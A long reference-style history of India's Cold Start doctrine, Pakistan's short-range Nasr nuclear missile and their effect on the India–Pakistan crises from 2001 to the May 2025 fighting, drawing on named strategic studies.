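# India's Cold Start doctrine and AI-accelerated conventional war under nuclear deterrence

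## 2001 to 2010: a slow mobilisation and the plan for a faster war

Cold Start is the common name for an Indian Army concept of fast, shallow attacks into Pakistan that would end before Pakistan had reason to use nuclear weapons. The army announced it in April 2004. India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since 1947, both have nuclear weapons, and India holds Pakistan's army responsible for militants who attack Indian cities and garrisons. Cold Start was meant to let India punish such attacks with tanks and aircraft. Pakistan answered with Nasr, a short-range nuclear-capable missile. The two countries fought for four days in May 2025, and in July 2026 India raised battle groups of the kind the concept called for. Much of the dispute over Cold Start is about time, especially how quickly an army can attack and how long leaders then have to decide on a response. Analysts now ask how AI-assisted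 surveillance and targeting affects the time leaders have to decide.

### Nuclear weapons and limited war

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. India's prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, then pledged that India would not use nuclear weapons first. His government wrote this "no first use" policy into a draft doctrine in August 1999 but did not make it official until January 2003 (Carnegie Endowment, 2014). The Prime Minister's Office (2003) stated that India would use nuclear weapons only to retaliate against a nuclear attack on Indian territory "or on Indian forces anywhere", which includes Indian tanks on Pakistani soil, and promised that the retaliation would be massive.

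Pakistan has refused to make a matching pledge. It has the weaker conventional forces and reserves the option of answering an invasion with nuclear weapons. The Rajya Sabha's *Review of nuclear defence policy* (2003) records that in early 2003 a member of India's upper house asked whether no first use could survive the Pakistani president's recent threat to use atomic weapons against a conventional Indian attack. The minister restated the policy. Pakistan keeps its nuclear threshold, the point at which it would use the weapons, deliberately vague. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the arsenal as head of the Strategic Plans Division, gave the clearest account of it. He named four conditions for nuclear use: India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroys a large part of its land or air forces, strangles its economy by blockade, or pushes it into political collapse.

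India and Pakistan first fought as nuclear states in 1999, when Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir, and occupied heights in the Kargil district. India drove them out over the summer and kept its own ground forces on its side of the line. Strategists saw this as a case of the stability–instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons make all-out war less likely and so make smaller attacks seem safer. Indian leaders concluded that they too could fight below the nuclear threshold. George Fernandes, the defence minister, said after Kargil that conventional war remained feasible within definite limits, and in January 2000 the army chief, General V P Malik, told a Delhi seminar that offensive operations were still possible despite the nuclear threat. Both were describing limited war, in which at least one side deliberately restricts its aims,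 area, duration or weapons. *India's Limited War Doctrine* (Ahmed, 2012) quotes the strategist Jasjit Singh as saying that India and Pakistan had once limited their wars by choice, but that nuclear weapons now obliged them to.

### Operation Parakram, 2001–02

The Indian army had planned for a different kind of war. Since the 1980s, under a scheme that General Krishnaswamy Sundarji refined, seven "holding corps" had guarded the border while three strike corps, large armoured formations based at Mathura, Ambala and Bhopal, waited far behind it. In a war, the strike corps would drive deep into Pakistan and destroy its two armoured reserves. India tried to use these forces as a threat in December 2001. The main sources for what followed are Ladwig's *An Overview and Assessment of the Indian Army's Cold Start Strategy* (2008) and *Cold start* (2016), an article by the retired Indian brigadier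 and analyst Gurmeet Kanwal.

- **13 December 2001.** Gunmen attack India's parliament while it is in session. Indian accounts blame one or other of two Pakistan-based groups, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. India demands that Pakistan ban both, hand over twenty named men and stop infiltration into Kashmir.
- **16 or 18 December.** India orders its largest mobilisation since the war of 1971, under the name Operation Parakram. Kanwal gives the earlier date and Ladwig the later.
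- **Late December to early January.** The strike corps take nearly three weeks to reach the border. Pakistan mobilises in the meantime and pulls troops away from the Afghan frontier, where the United States needs them against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. American and British officials press India to wait.
- **12 January 2002.** Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, denounces terrorism in the name of Kashmir on national television and promises a crackdown. India's political case for war weakens just as its armour is ready.
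- **14 May 2002.** Militants attack the family quarters of an Indian garrison at Kaluchak, near Jammu. War again looks close, but Pakistan's army is by now in its defences.
- **16 October 2002.** India orders its forces to stand down after ten months and an estimated $2 billion.

Vajpayee and his senior ministers called the operation a success because it had pushed the United States and Pakistan to act against the militant groups. A former army chief, Shankar Roychowdhury, called it a "pointless gesture". India had got none of the men it wanted, and deaths from terrorist attacks in Kashmir kept rising.

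The army's own review attributed the slow mobilisation to the structure of the force. The strike corps were too big to move quickly and too conspicuous to achieve surprise, because Pakistani intelligence had only three formations to watch. The holding corps were already at the border but had little power to attack. General S Padmanabhan, the army chief during the crisis, later asked why his holding corps could not do the strike corps' work "from a cold start", and the phrase became the doctrine's name.

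That diagnosis explains January 2002 better than it explains May. By the time of the Kaluchak attack in May, the strike corps had been in place for months, yet India still held back. Kanwal argues that Pakistan had also mobilised by then, so even a large offensive might have ended in stalemate. India lacked a lead over Pakistan, and a quicker deployment would help only if it produced one. Ladwig adds that the government had ordered the mobilisation without telling the armed forces what it was supposed to achieve, a failing that reorganising divisions could not fix.

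### The design of Cold Start

General N C Vij, Padmanabhan's successor, announced the new concept after a commanders' conference in April 2004. The operational details are secret. Most later writers use Ladwig's account, which appeared first in an academic article, *A Cold Start for Hot Wars?* (Ladwig, 2007), and then in the 2008 conference paper, from which these figures come.

| | Strike-corps doctrine | Cold Start |
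|---|---|---|
| Attacking force | Three strike corps | Eight division-sized integrated battle groups |
| Starting position | Bases deep inside India | Close to the border |
| Time from order to attack | Nearly three weeks in 2001–02 | 72 to 96 hours for the first three to five groups |
| Depth | Deep enough to destroy Pakistan's armoured reserves | 50 to 80 km |
| Corps on the border | Defend | Defend and make limited attacks |
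| Air power | Win control of the air, then support the ground attack | Close support for each battle group |
| Intended result | A crippling defeat | Damage to the Pakistan Army, and land to bargain with |

An integrated battle group is a self-contained formation of armour, mechanised infantry and artillery. On the order to attack, the border corps, renamed "pivot corps", would begin to man their defensive positions. The first battle groups would cross into Pakistan before the corps had finished deploying, on several routes at once, and fight day and night. Strike aircraft and attack helicopters would supply much of the heavy fire, so that the army could concentrate firepower without massing troops into a target for a nuclear weapon. The attack would be spread over as many as eight sectors to leave Pakistani commanders unsure where to send their reserves. The groups would then halt and hold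 the land they had taken, which India would trade for concessions. Sankaran's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas* describes the expected concession as the extradition of militants.

The 72-to-96-hour target follows from geography. Most of Pakistan's army is based near the border and can reach its wartime positions within 72 hours. Even if India met the target, its forces would at best be ready at the same time as Pakistan's, unless Pakistan was late to notice India's order to mobilise. The planners therefore emphasised surprise.

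Ladwig regards Cold Start as a break with a defensive military tradition. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) sees continuity. It argues that an older doctrine of using large army formations to seize territory as a bargaining chip had shaped India's wars since 1965, and that Cold Start made this doctrine more efficient without rethinking it. They differ mainly over how to describe the past, and agree that Cold Start relied on captured land to exert pressure.

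The amount of land India would try to take is less settled than the table suggests. In *Army chief says military must prepare for Cold Start*, the defence journalist Ajai Shukla (2017) describes eight to ten battle groups attacking within 48 hours to open gaps, through which the strike corps then advance towards Pakistan's large towns. Kanwal also wants commanders to be free to follow up a successful thrust with a strike corps. A Pakistani general watching the first 50 km of an advance could not know whether India planned to stop there or send in the strike corps.

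### Whether such a war would stay limited

The Indian argument is that a division can seize and hold a strip of ground but cannot destroy a state, so Pakistan's leaders would never have to choose between nuclear use and extinction. Ladwig doubts that Pakistan would see an advance of 50 to 80 km as shallow. He cites the Indian analyst C Raja Mohan, who noted that neither country had ever penetrated more than 15 to 20 km into the other. (Mohan can only have meant the western front, since Indian troops took Dhaka in 1971.) Several of Pakistan's important cities, roads and railways lie within the planned depth. The operation's aims also come close to meeting two of Kidwai's four conditions for nuclear use, the loss of much territory and the loss of much of the army. Kanwal recommends shallow thrusts to stay clear of the red lines, yet he also writes that if a Kashmir conflict spills into the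 plains, India must use its full combat power to destroy the Pakistan Army's combat potential. It is hard to see how a campaign could do that without meeting Kidwai's second condition.

Pakistan would also have to recognise the limits while the attack was under way. Ladwig finds a contradiction in the concept, because keeping a war limited takes clear signals of intent, while manoeuvre warfare, which the Indian army adopted in 2004, works by confusing the enemy's commanders and outpacing their decisions. Jasjit Singh had warned as early as 1998 that manoeuvre was the kind of warfare more likely to bring on a nuclear threat. Indian planners counted it an advantage that Pakistan had too few reconnaissance assets to follow eight battle groups at once, but the same shortage would prevent Pakistan's commanders from telling where the groups intended to stop.

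Kanwal's answer is deterrence. He writes that most Indian strategists think a Pakistani nuclear strike would be suicidal because India would retaliate massively. But he concedes that India's leaders would not take that decision lightly, which weakens the threat. Ahmed quotes another Indian officer, Prakash Menon, who thought it nonsensical to risk everything for modest objectives and wanted India to give up massive retaliation for that reason. If Pakistan used one small nuclear weapon against an armoured column on Pakistani soil, India would have to choose between destroying cities over a border operation and not carrying out its threat.

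Someone must also be able to stop the war, but speed that keeps out American mediators would keep out the Indian cabinet too. Ladwig describes elected leaders with little interest in military planning and a defence ministry that shuts officers out of policy, so the armed forces plan largely by themselves. He found no sign that politicians had given much guidance on Cold Start. He also reports that some in the army believed delay in 2002 had let politicians lose their nerve. Cold Start seems to rest on an unspoken assumption that a fast enough operation would leave them no chance to call it off.

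Even a war that stayed limited might not have worked. Theorists of coercion hold that limited force changes an opponent's behaviour only when the opponent cares less about the issue than the side using force, and Kashmir matters greatly to both countries. Punishment heavy enough to change Pakistan's behaviour might also cross its threshold for using nuclear weapons. Ladwig warned in 2008 that a working Cold Start could lead Pakistan to lower that threshold, raise the readiness of its arsenal or build tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for battlefield use. Pakistan first tested Nasr, its short-range nuclear-capable missile, in 2011.

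In 2008 the danger was not yet immediate, because the army could not carry out the plan. By the estimates that Ladwig collected, it had a tenth of the self-propelled guns it needed and less than 15 per cent of the helicopter lift. Only about a third of the force had the transport to move around India, let alone across a border. The army was also short of more than 11,000 junior officers, and manoeuvre warfare depends on their initiative. The air force thought that tying aircraft to particular ground units was a misuse of them, and it was buying for air combat and deep strikes instead. Ladwig put full implementation more than a decade away. *The challenge of changing Indian military doctrine*, which Ladwig published a year later, repeated most of these findings.

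Kanwal gives more weight to the exercises that the army held almost every year from 2004, several of them based on scenarios involving nuclear weapons. He cites a retired brigadier, Arun Sahgal, who said they had cut days, if not weeks, from the strike corps' mobilisation. This is evidence that the army had become faster, but the exercises could not show how Pakistan would respond.

### Whether Cold Start was ever policy

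On 26 November 2008, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba began a three-day attack on Mumbai that killed 166 people. The army had designed its concept for such an occasion, but India did not strike back. Shivshankar Menon, then the foreign secretary, had urged visible retaliation against the group's headquarters at Muridke or its camps in Pakistan-held Kashmir. In his book *Choices* (2016), he explained why he later came to think that restraint had been right. He argued that an attack would have led the world to see an act of terrorism as one more India–Pakistan quarrel. It would also have rallied Pakistanis behind an unpopular army and weakened a new civilian government, while the camps were tin sheds that the group could quickly rebuild. War would also have hurt India's economy during a global financial crisis.

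Menon does not list slow mobilisation among the reasons for India's restraint after the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Cold Start would have shortened the time between the government's order and the army's offensive, but the government gave no order. Menon added that no Indian government could make the same choice after another attack like Mumbai.

Timothy Roemer, the US ambassador in Delhi, called the doctrine "a mixture of myth and reality" in a secret cable of February 2010, US Embassy New Delhi's *Cold Start* (2010), which WikiLeaks later released. He described a developed plan of attack that India could launch within 72 hours, but said that the government that announced it had lost power soon afterwards and its successor had never publicly embraced it. Several very senior officials, including the former national security adviser M K Narayanan, told the Americans that they had never endorsed it.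 Roemer expected mixed results if India tried the plan, and suspected that its existence was more useful than its execution would be, since it reassured the Indian public and unsettled Pakistan. Pakistan had known about Cold Start since 2004, yet this had not prompted it to prevent attacks on India. This made Roemer doubt both the plan's deterrent value and the sincerity of the alarm that Pakistani generals expressed to American visitors.

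Indian generals meanwhile gave different accounts. General Deepak Kapoor, army chief until early 2010, had spoken of limited war "under a nuclear overhang", and Pakistan used his remarks to justify refusing American requests to shift most of its troops to the fight against the Taliban, according to The Diplomat (2010). His successor, V K Singh, said in September 2010 that there was nothing called Cold Start. Rediff's *India has no 'Cold Start' doctrine* (2010) reports that he repeated this in December, when reporters asked him about Roemer's cable. Both denials were narrower than the headlines, because Singh said each time that the army had contingency plans and added in December that it practised them, as *The advantages of 'Cold Start Minor'*, from the Delhi defence institute IDSA, points out. On Army Day in 2012 the army chief, quoted in IDSA's *Reopening the Debate on Limited War*, claimed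 that what had taken 15 days in Parakram now took seven, and might take three in another two years. Earlier chiefs had preferred the term "proactive strategy". The army's published doctrine of 2004 does little to settle the matter, since it mentions limited war only twice.

The denials ended in January 2017. General Bipin Rawat, army chief for less than a week, told India Today that "the Cold Start doctrine exists for conventional military operations" (quoted in Dawn's *Has India's army revived its 'Cold Start' doctrine?*). He added that any decision to conduct such operations would involve the government and its Cabinet Committee on Security. A week later, Shukla asked him about the army's shortages. Rawat answered that an army can overcome its weaknesses only once it accepts the strategy that exposes them, and that he had spoken out so that field commanders would know what to prepare for.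 In Islamabad, Salik (2016) took the admission as proof that Western scholars had been wrong to call Pakistan's fears imaginary. His paper, *Cold Start*, appeared in a journal issue dated slightly earlier than the interview it discusses.

Together, the statements fit a real army plan that soldiers rehearsed but that no Indian government is known to have adopted. Vipin Narang and Ladwig thought Rawat had made India's position worse. They wrote in The Hindu that the army still lacked the troops, tanks and air support for the more ambitious versions of Cold Start, so India was claiming a capability it did not have and giving Pakistan a justification for enlarging its conventional and nuclear forces.

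## 2011 to 2020: Pakistan's battlefield nuclear missile

Pakistan first test-fired Nasr, also called Hatf-IX, on 19 April 2011. The military's press office gave its range as 60 km, the shortest of any Pakistani missile, and said it carried a nuclear warhead "of appropriate yield". The launcher is a truck adapted from a Chinese rocket-artillery vehicle, with two tubes in the first test and four from 2012. The crew can fire and drive off before the enemy hits back. Khalid Kidwai, by then retired from the Strategic Plans Division, said in 2015 that the army had taken Nasr into service. Pakistan has not published the warhead's yield. Nayyar and Mian (2015), in *Searching for Method in the Madness*, put it between a fraction of a kiloton and a few kilotons, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

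### Whether a nuclear warhead fits

Some analysts doubted that Pakistan could build a warhead small enough for so thin a missile. Early estimates put Nasr's diameter at 300 mm, because the Chinese vehicle normally fires rockets of that size. Nagappa, Vishwanathan and Malhotra (2013), in *Hatf-IX/NASR*, a study from the National Institute of Advanced Studies in Bangalore, measured the missile from launch photographs. For scale, they used the distance between the truck's wheels, which they took to be 2,375 mm, the figure for another Pakistani launch truck. The pair of launch tubes looks about that wide in the photographs. Subtracting the walls, the mounting plate and the gap between the tubes left 766 mm for the inside width of each square tube. The missile sits with its fins pointing into the corners, and each fin looks about as long as the body is wide, so the body's diameter is a third of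 the tube's diagonal, or 766 × √2 ÷ 3 = 361 mm. The same method gives a length of 5.4 m, of which the front 1.6 m holds the warhead.

They estimated that fourteen of sixteen American low-yield warheads would fit into that space, but they doubted Pakistan's ability to make one. Its 1998 tests used highly enriched uranium, and they thought a warhead this narrow would probably need plutonium in a "linear implosion" design, in which explosives squeeze a rugby-ball-shaped core from both ends. This takes about twice as much plutonium as squeezing a sphere, and Pakistan has never tested such a device. They reported that India had chosen to ignore Nasr for these reasons.

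However, they also found that a rocket motor of Nasr's size could carry a 100–150 kg payload more than 300 km, and that the fuel for a 60 km flight would fit into a thinner missile. They concluded that the warhead's size had probably dictated the missile's diameter. An untested warhead might fail, but an Indian commander could hardly send a division across the border assuming it would.

Plutonium supply is a firmer constraint. The Pakistani scholar Mansoor Ahmed (2016), in *Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons and Their Impact on Stability*, estimated that Pakistan had 150 to 190 kg, enough for about 45 warheads of ordinary design. Assigning four Nasr missiles to each of Cold Start's eight battle groups would take more than 250 kg if every warhead used linear implosion. He thought one missile per group more plausible, unless Pakistan had built a very small spherical device.

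### Pakistan's case for Nasr

Kidwai's four conditions for nuclear use all describe national disasters. Pakistani planners feared that India would not believe a Pakistani threat to destroy its cities over the loss of a strip of borderland, and so might feel free to seize one. Nagappa and colleagues quote Air Commodore Adil Sultan of the Strategic Plans Division, who wrote that Pakistan had to close this gap to "deny India the space to launch limited military operations".

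Pakistan calls the resulting policy full-spectrum deterrence. In Sultan's account, it deters limited incursions at the tactical level, a sizeable offensive at the operational level, and all-out war at the strategic level. Leaders could answer an attack in proportion to its size and still hold the larger weapons in reserve. He compares this with NATO's Cold War strategy of flexible response, which also relied on nuclear weapons to offset a stronger army. Kidwai said that Nasr would "pour cold water on Cold Start", and in 2015 he said that its main purpose was "to ensure that war will not break out". Tasleem and Dalton (2019), in *Nuclear Emulation*, found that Pakistani officials and scholars believe India's advances force Pakistan to build a larger and more varied arsenal.

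Two retired brigadiers who had directed the division's arms control branch disagreed. Naeem Salik argued that the existing deterrent had already proved itself in the crises of 2001–02 and 2008. In his view, Nasr moved Pakistan from threatening punishment towards "deterrence by denial", or convincing India that its attack would fail on the battlefield, which requires preparing to fight a nuclear war. Feroz Hassan Khan called battlefield weapons "extremely destabilizing". The official position is that Nasr exists only to deter. Salik's distinction matters because stopping an armoured division would take a great many warheads, not just the one needed for a warning shot.

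### What it would take to stop an armoured advance

Tanks survive nuclear explosions well. Heat does little to them, and the blast has to reach about three times atmospheric pressure to knock one out. A one-kiloton weapon that explodes 150 m above the ground produces that pressure out to about 170 m. The distance grows only with the cube root of the yield, so a 15-kiloton weapon reaches about 420 m. Radiation disables crews over a much larger area.

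Nayyar and Mian calculated the losses for tanks 100 m apart. An army that expects a nuclear attack would spread out further. At 300 m apart, the same tanks cover nine times the area, so each weapon would cause a ninth of the losses. The last two columns apply that correction to a force of 500 tanks, assuming perfect aim and no overlap between explosions.

| Yield (kilotons) | Tanks destroyed by blast, 100 m apart | Crews disabled by radiation, 100 m apart | Weapons to destroy 500 tanks, 300 m apart | Weapons to disable 500 crews, 300 m apart |
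|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 450 | 41 |
| 5 | 32 | 190 | 141 | 24 |
| 10 | 48 | 290 | 94 | 16 |
| 15 | 64 | 360 | 70 | 13 |

At Nasr's probable yields, destroying the tanks would take more warheads than Pakistan has ever had. Disabling the crews would take two or three dozen, most of the warheads its plutonium stock allowed in 2016. Crews may also keep fighting for hours before radiation sickness sets in.

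Other estimates differ, but all suggest the task would be difficult. Mansoor Ahmed estimates that 500 well-dispersed tanks would require 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, and cites the analyst Ashley Tellis's 2001 estimate that disabling an armoured division would take 37 weapons. Nagappa and colleagues calculate 27 one-kiloton missiles for each square kilometre of closely packed tanks. They appear to have treated the 170 m as the diameter of the damaged circle when it is the radius, and correcting this lowers the number to about 11. Pakistan could halt a division without destroying every tank, so all these figures overstate the number of weapons it would need.

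The explosions would probably take place in Pakistan. Five hundred tanks spaced 300 m apart occupy 45 square kilometres. Pakistan's Punjab province averages roughly 500 people per square kilometre, so an area that size would hold more than 20,000 unprotected civilians. Sankaran argues in *Pakistan's Battlefield Nuclear Policy*, published in International Security, that using battlefield nuclear weapons on Indian troops inside Pakistan would kill and injure large numbers of Pakistani civilians. A later exchange in the same journal, *Battling over Pakistan's Battlefield Nuclear Weapons* (2016), puts his estimate at hundreds of thousands of immediate deaths. That is at least several times the rough figure above, but an attack on several battle groups, or on one near a city, could reach it. Lahore is 20 km from the border. Nayyar and Mian note that evacuation would reduce the toll, but an offensive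 that starts within four days of the order would leave little time to evacuate.

Pakistani planners insist that they would not fire Nasr at populated areas inside Pakistan. Whether they could avoid doing so would depend on how early they fired. According to a Naval Postgraduate School study that Mansoor Ahmed cites, when Indian troops have advanced 3 km, Pakistan could still hit the forces behind them on the Indian side of the border. At 20 km it could strike on either side, and at 35 km only on its own soil, so waiting would shift the deaths from India to Pakistan.

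Sankaran also argues that Pakistan did not need a new missile for this. Its Abdali missile normally flies 180 km but would land 60 km away if launched almost straight up. A 15-kiloton warhead that explodes higher than usual damages about as much ground as a five-kiloton one. If he is right, Nasr mainly gave Pakistan a way to signal to India that it has prepared to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield, since the missile cannot reach targets beyond it.

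### Who gives the order to fire

Nasr's short range forces its crews to work close to the front. Nayyar and Mian note that the launcher is easy to tell apart from other traffic and may not be able to leave the road. According to *Deterrence Adrift?* (French, 2016), retired Indian officers have said in unofficial talks that India would attack any launchers it detected without waiting for them to fire. A Pakistani commander who expects to lose his missiles this way has a reason to fire them first. French, a researcher at the US Naval War College, thought that India would struggle to find the launchers, although their short range narrows the search. AI-assisted detection has since reopened that question.

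The battery commander may also have to wait a long time for permission to fire. Nagappa and colleagues estimate that the order would take six hours to two days to arrive, and French notes that the US Army in the 1970s allowed 24 hours. By then the Indian tanks could have moved away, mixed with Pakistani troops or overrun the battery. India might also jam the radio signal that carries the launch codes. Pakistan could avoid the delay by giving field commanders authority to fire in advance, as Mansoor Ahmed says NATO did in Central Europe. Feroz Hassan Khan expected Pakistan to do the same in war, because it would value a usable weapon above central control.

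Sankaran uses the 1965 war to show the danger of giving field officers nuclear weapons and the authority to fire them. Pakistan suffered a major defeat at Kasur, near Lahore, and the next day won an important battle at Sialkot that brought the war to a standstill. An officer at Kasur with that authority might have used nuclear weapons to avert a defeat that Pakistan survived.

Pakistan replies that no field commander will have that authority. The decision belongs to the National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and service chiefs under the prime minister, in which the army has the most influence. Officials say they will not station Nasr at the front or delegate its use. Each warhead has a lock that opens with a twelve-character code, which the committee would send only after deciding to fire. The local commander might then choose the target. South Asian Voices, an online journal,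 published a related argument that Nasr is a weapon of deterrence because the army's corps do not control it.

These arrangements make a rogue launch less likely, but they do less to reduce the pressure to fire early. The National Command Authority, like a battery commander, would know that India might destroy the launchers before Pakistan used them. Holding Nasr in the rear until late in the battle would protect it, but by then the Indian force might be among Pakistani towns. Sultan has said that Pakistan could use battlefield weapons "as late as possible and as early as necessary", which doesn't specify how its leaders would know when to use them.

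Those leaders could also receive false information. Two days after the Mumbai attack began in 2008, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened President Asif Ali Zardari with war, and Pakistan put its army and air force on their highest alert. Pakistani investigators later traced the call to a militant in a Pakistani prison.

### India's threat of massive retaliation

India promises massive retaliation even for a small nuclear attack. The draft doctrine of 1999 had described retaliation only as "punitive". Shyam Saran, a former foreign secretary, defended the policy in 2013 by arguing that any nuclear exchange would "swiftly and inexorably escalate to the strategic level". On this view, Pakistan cannot use Nasr to fight a limited nuclear war, and saying so in advance is the best way to prevent the missile's use.

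Many Indian specialists doubt that their government would carry out its threat of massive retaliation. *India's Nuclear Options and Escalation Dominance* (Dalton and Perkovich, 2016), a Carnegie Endowment study, collects their objections. The journalist Manoj Joshi reports that some Indians think a massive response to a single warning explosion is neither likely nor in India's interest. Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear expert, writes that Pakistan accepts that India has the weapons but doubts that India is willing to inflict such damage, and risk more damage to itself, over a threat that is "not itself mortal". P R Chari, an Indian strategist, considered massive retaliation hardly credible because it would lead to India's own destruction.

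Each policy makes the other riskier. Pakistan can use Nasr only if it believes India's threat to retaliate is a bluff, and India can send in its army only if it believes that threat will deter Pakistan. If both act on those beliefs, they will learn who was wrong only after a nuclear weapon has been used.

Returning to the word "punitive" would give India more choice in how to respond. Some strategists go further and want India to have small nuclear weapons of its own. Evan Montgomery and Eric Edelman, two American defence specialists, argue that India could then answer a battlefield nuclear strike in kind, a threat Pakistan would find easier to believe than one to destroy its cities. In their view, Pakistan would have to raise its nuclear threshold, and India could again threaten to answer terrorism with a conventional attack. Pakistan might even restrain the militants to avoid such an attack.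 The aim is "escalation dominance", the ability to raise the level of fighting in ways that hurt an opponent who cannot do the same in return.

Dalton and Perkovich find the logic persuasive in theory, but say India would need to cover more than 100 military targets and might have to triple its stockpile. Its main weapons reactor produced enough plutonium for perhaps five warheads a year. India would also need smaller warheads, more accurate missiles and a way to find mobile launchers quickly. Its civilian leaders, who have long kept military officers out of nuclear planning, would have to include them. Even then, the wind would carry fallout from explosions in Pakistan over India's farmland and cities for much of the year.

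They also doubt that India could keep such a war limited. NATO spent decades on the problem, and its war games suggested that battlefield nuclear weapons would cause millions of casualties without ensuring victory for whoever fired first. Indian tactical weapons would put Pakistani commanders under more pressure to fire their own before losing them. Dalton and Perkovich conclude that India has no use for such weapons unless it intends to send troops into Pakistan, as under a doctrine like Cold Start, and that there is little reason to expect the weapons to make Pakistan act against militant groups.

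### Whether Nasr deterred Cold Start

Pakistani officials credit Nasr with removing India's option of limited war, and India has not launched a Cold Start-style ground offensive. But India also held back in 2002 and 2008, before Nasr existed. The missile may have strengthened India's restraint, but the record cannot show by how much, because India already had strong reasons to hold back.

One was the danger of a wider conventional war. French argues that even a shallow offensive would probably spiral, and most of his argument would hold without Nasr. Pakistan's army doctrine of 2011 calls for its corps to be ready within 24 to 48 hours, before the first Indian groups were due to attack. It also provides for counter-attacks into India, whose main road to Kashmir runs within 10 km of the border. India would have to mobilise its strike corps to guard against these counter-attacks. It would also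 have to bomb Pakistani air bases and the roads that carried reinforcements, to protect its advancing troops. Pakistan, already inclined to assume the worst, would see these moves as preparations for a full invasion. No war has tested French's argument, but each step is plausible and follows from the published plans of one army or the other.

Sankaran thinks Pakistan's missile had little to deter because the threat from Cold Start was exaggerated, and he points to the Indian army's equipment. India had about 3,900 tanks in 2003 and 4,000 in 2014, while its armoured infantry fighting vehicles fell from 1,600 to 1,445. An army preparing for fast armoured attacks would presumably have bought more of both. His evidence shows that India lacked the full version of Cold Start, but it was developing a smaller one. According to French, India had added an armoured brigade to each of four corps on the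 border, and outside experts estimated that the strike corps could mobilise in five to seven days, in line with the army chief's 2012 claim. Sankaran also wrote before Rawat publicly acknowledged the doctrine in 2017.

Tarapore (2020) argues in the Carnegie paper *The Army in Indian Military Strategy* that the plan was unsound whatever Pakistan did with its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's forces are nearly equal to India's in Kashmir and Punjab, where the fighting would take place, so India probably could not take enough land to force concessions. Kidwai said much the same in 2015 when he spoke of "a healthy balance between the conventional forces". If that is true, Pakistan needed Nasr less than its planners claimed. Tarapore nonetheless holds Cold Start responsible for the missile, because the plan, though unsound, led Pakistan to make nuclear weapons part of its defence against a border attack.

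The best evidence that nuclear risk changed Indian thinking is a February 2014 speech by Ajit Doval, a former intelligence chief who became national security adviser three months later. He proposed working on Pakistan's economic, political and internal weaknesses because this involved no nuclear war and "no engagement of troops". French reads this as a tacit admission that a ground attack carries a risk of nuclear escalation. Doval did not mention Nasr in the passage French quotes, and Pakistan's larger weapons would have given him the same reason for caution.

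## 2016 to 2026: missile strikes, the May 2025 fighting and new battle groups

Shashank Joshi's *India and the Four Day War* (2010) raised the possibility that no Indian government would ever attack undisputed Pakistani soil, because the risk of a nuclear exchange was too high. India made such an attack in 2019, using only aircraft, and a much larger one in May 2025, using aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. It did not send troops across the international border either time.

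### The raids of 2016 and 2019

Narendra Modi became prime minister in May 2014 and made Doval his national security adviser. In September 2016 militants killed 19 soldiers at an army base at Uri, in Kashmir. Eleven days later Indian special forces crossed the Line of Control at night, attacked what India called staging posts for infiltrators, and returned by morning. Soldiers on both sides had made such raids for years without admitting it, but this time the Indian government announced the raid. Pakistan denied that it had happened, so it had no need to retaliate.

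In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama. Twelve days later Indian jets struck deeper into Pakistan than India's previous raid had, bombing what India described as a Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp near Balakot, in a Pakistani province outside disputed Kashmir. It was India's first air strike on Pakistan since 1971. Satellite images showed little damage. Pakistan sent its own aircraft the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot, whom it soon released. During the fighting, Indian air defences mistakenly shot down one of India's own helicopters.

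### Fifteen days, then nine targets

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians in a meadow near Pahalgam, a resort in Indian-held Kashmir. Many witnesses said the gunmen had picked out Hindu men. Indian investigators later linked the attackers to Lashkar-e-Taiba, and Pakistan denied any part in the attack.

Two accounts cover what followed. The political scientist Christopher Clary wrote *Four Days in May* (2025) for the Stimson Center within three weeks of the ceasefire. Ladwig had nine more months of evidence for *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (2026). Sindoor was India's name for the operation.

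India waited fifteen days before it struck. Meanwhile, it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, and military planners settled the targets and timing in early May. Cold Start's designers had wanted to attack within four days, before foreign mediators could intervene. The longer wait did India little diplomatic harm in 2025. Most governments accepted that Pakistan bore some responsibility, and on 8 May the American vice president, J D Vance, still called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". But the delay gave Pakistan time to empty the likely targets and prepare its air force.

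Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites it linked to militants, five in Pakistan-held Kashmir and four in Pakistan's Punjab. Army artillery and drones seem to have hit the seven nearest to Indian-held Kashmir. The air force fired cruise missiles and glide bombs at the other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur. Muridke was the Lashkar-e-Taiba headquarters that Menon had wanted to hit after the Mumbai attack. Bahawalpur, long associated with Jaish-e-Mohammed, is about 100 km from the border, farther than the 50 to 80 km that Cold Start's battle groups were meant to advance.

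India attacked no Pakistani military sites that night, and publicly stressed this. Air forces normally begin by destroying the enemy's radars and anti-aircraft missiles, but India left Pakistan's intact, and Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft without crossing the border. An Indian defence attaché later told a seminar that political limits on targets had caused the losses. Senior commanders denied any political interference, and Ladwig notes that the armed forces may have set the limits themselves. He had pointed out in 2008 that Cold Start would require India to signal restraint and surprise its enemy at the same time. The air force faced a similar problem in 2025, when the restraint meant to reassure Pakistan also exposed Indian pilots to attack.

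Clary thinks the fighting could have ended there, since India had punished the militants and Pakistan had inflicted losses on India in return. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that these losses were not enough to deter another Indian attack.

### Drones and radars, 7 to 9 May

That night Pakistan sent drones against fifteen places, by India's count, and more the following night. Ladwig cites estimates of over 300 drones in the first wave and about 600 in the second. Many were cheap decoys, apparently meant to make Indian crews switch on their radars so that Pakistan could locate them. Indian gunfire and jamming stopped most of the drones, and the damage was slight.

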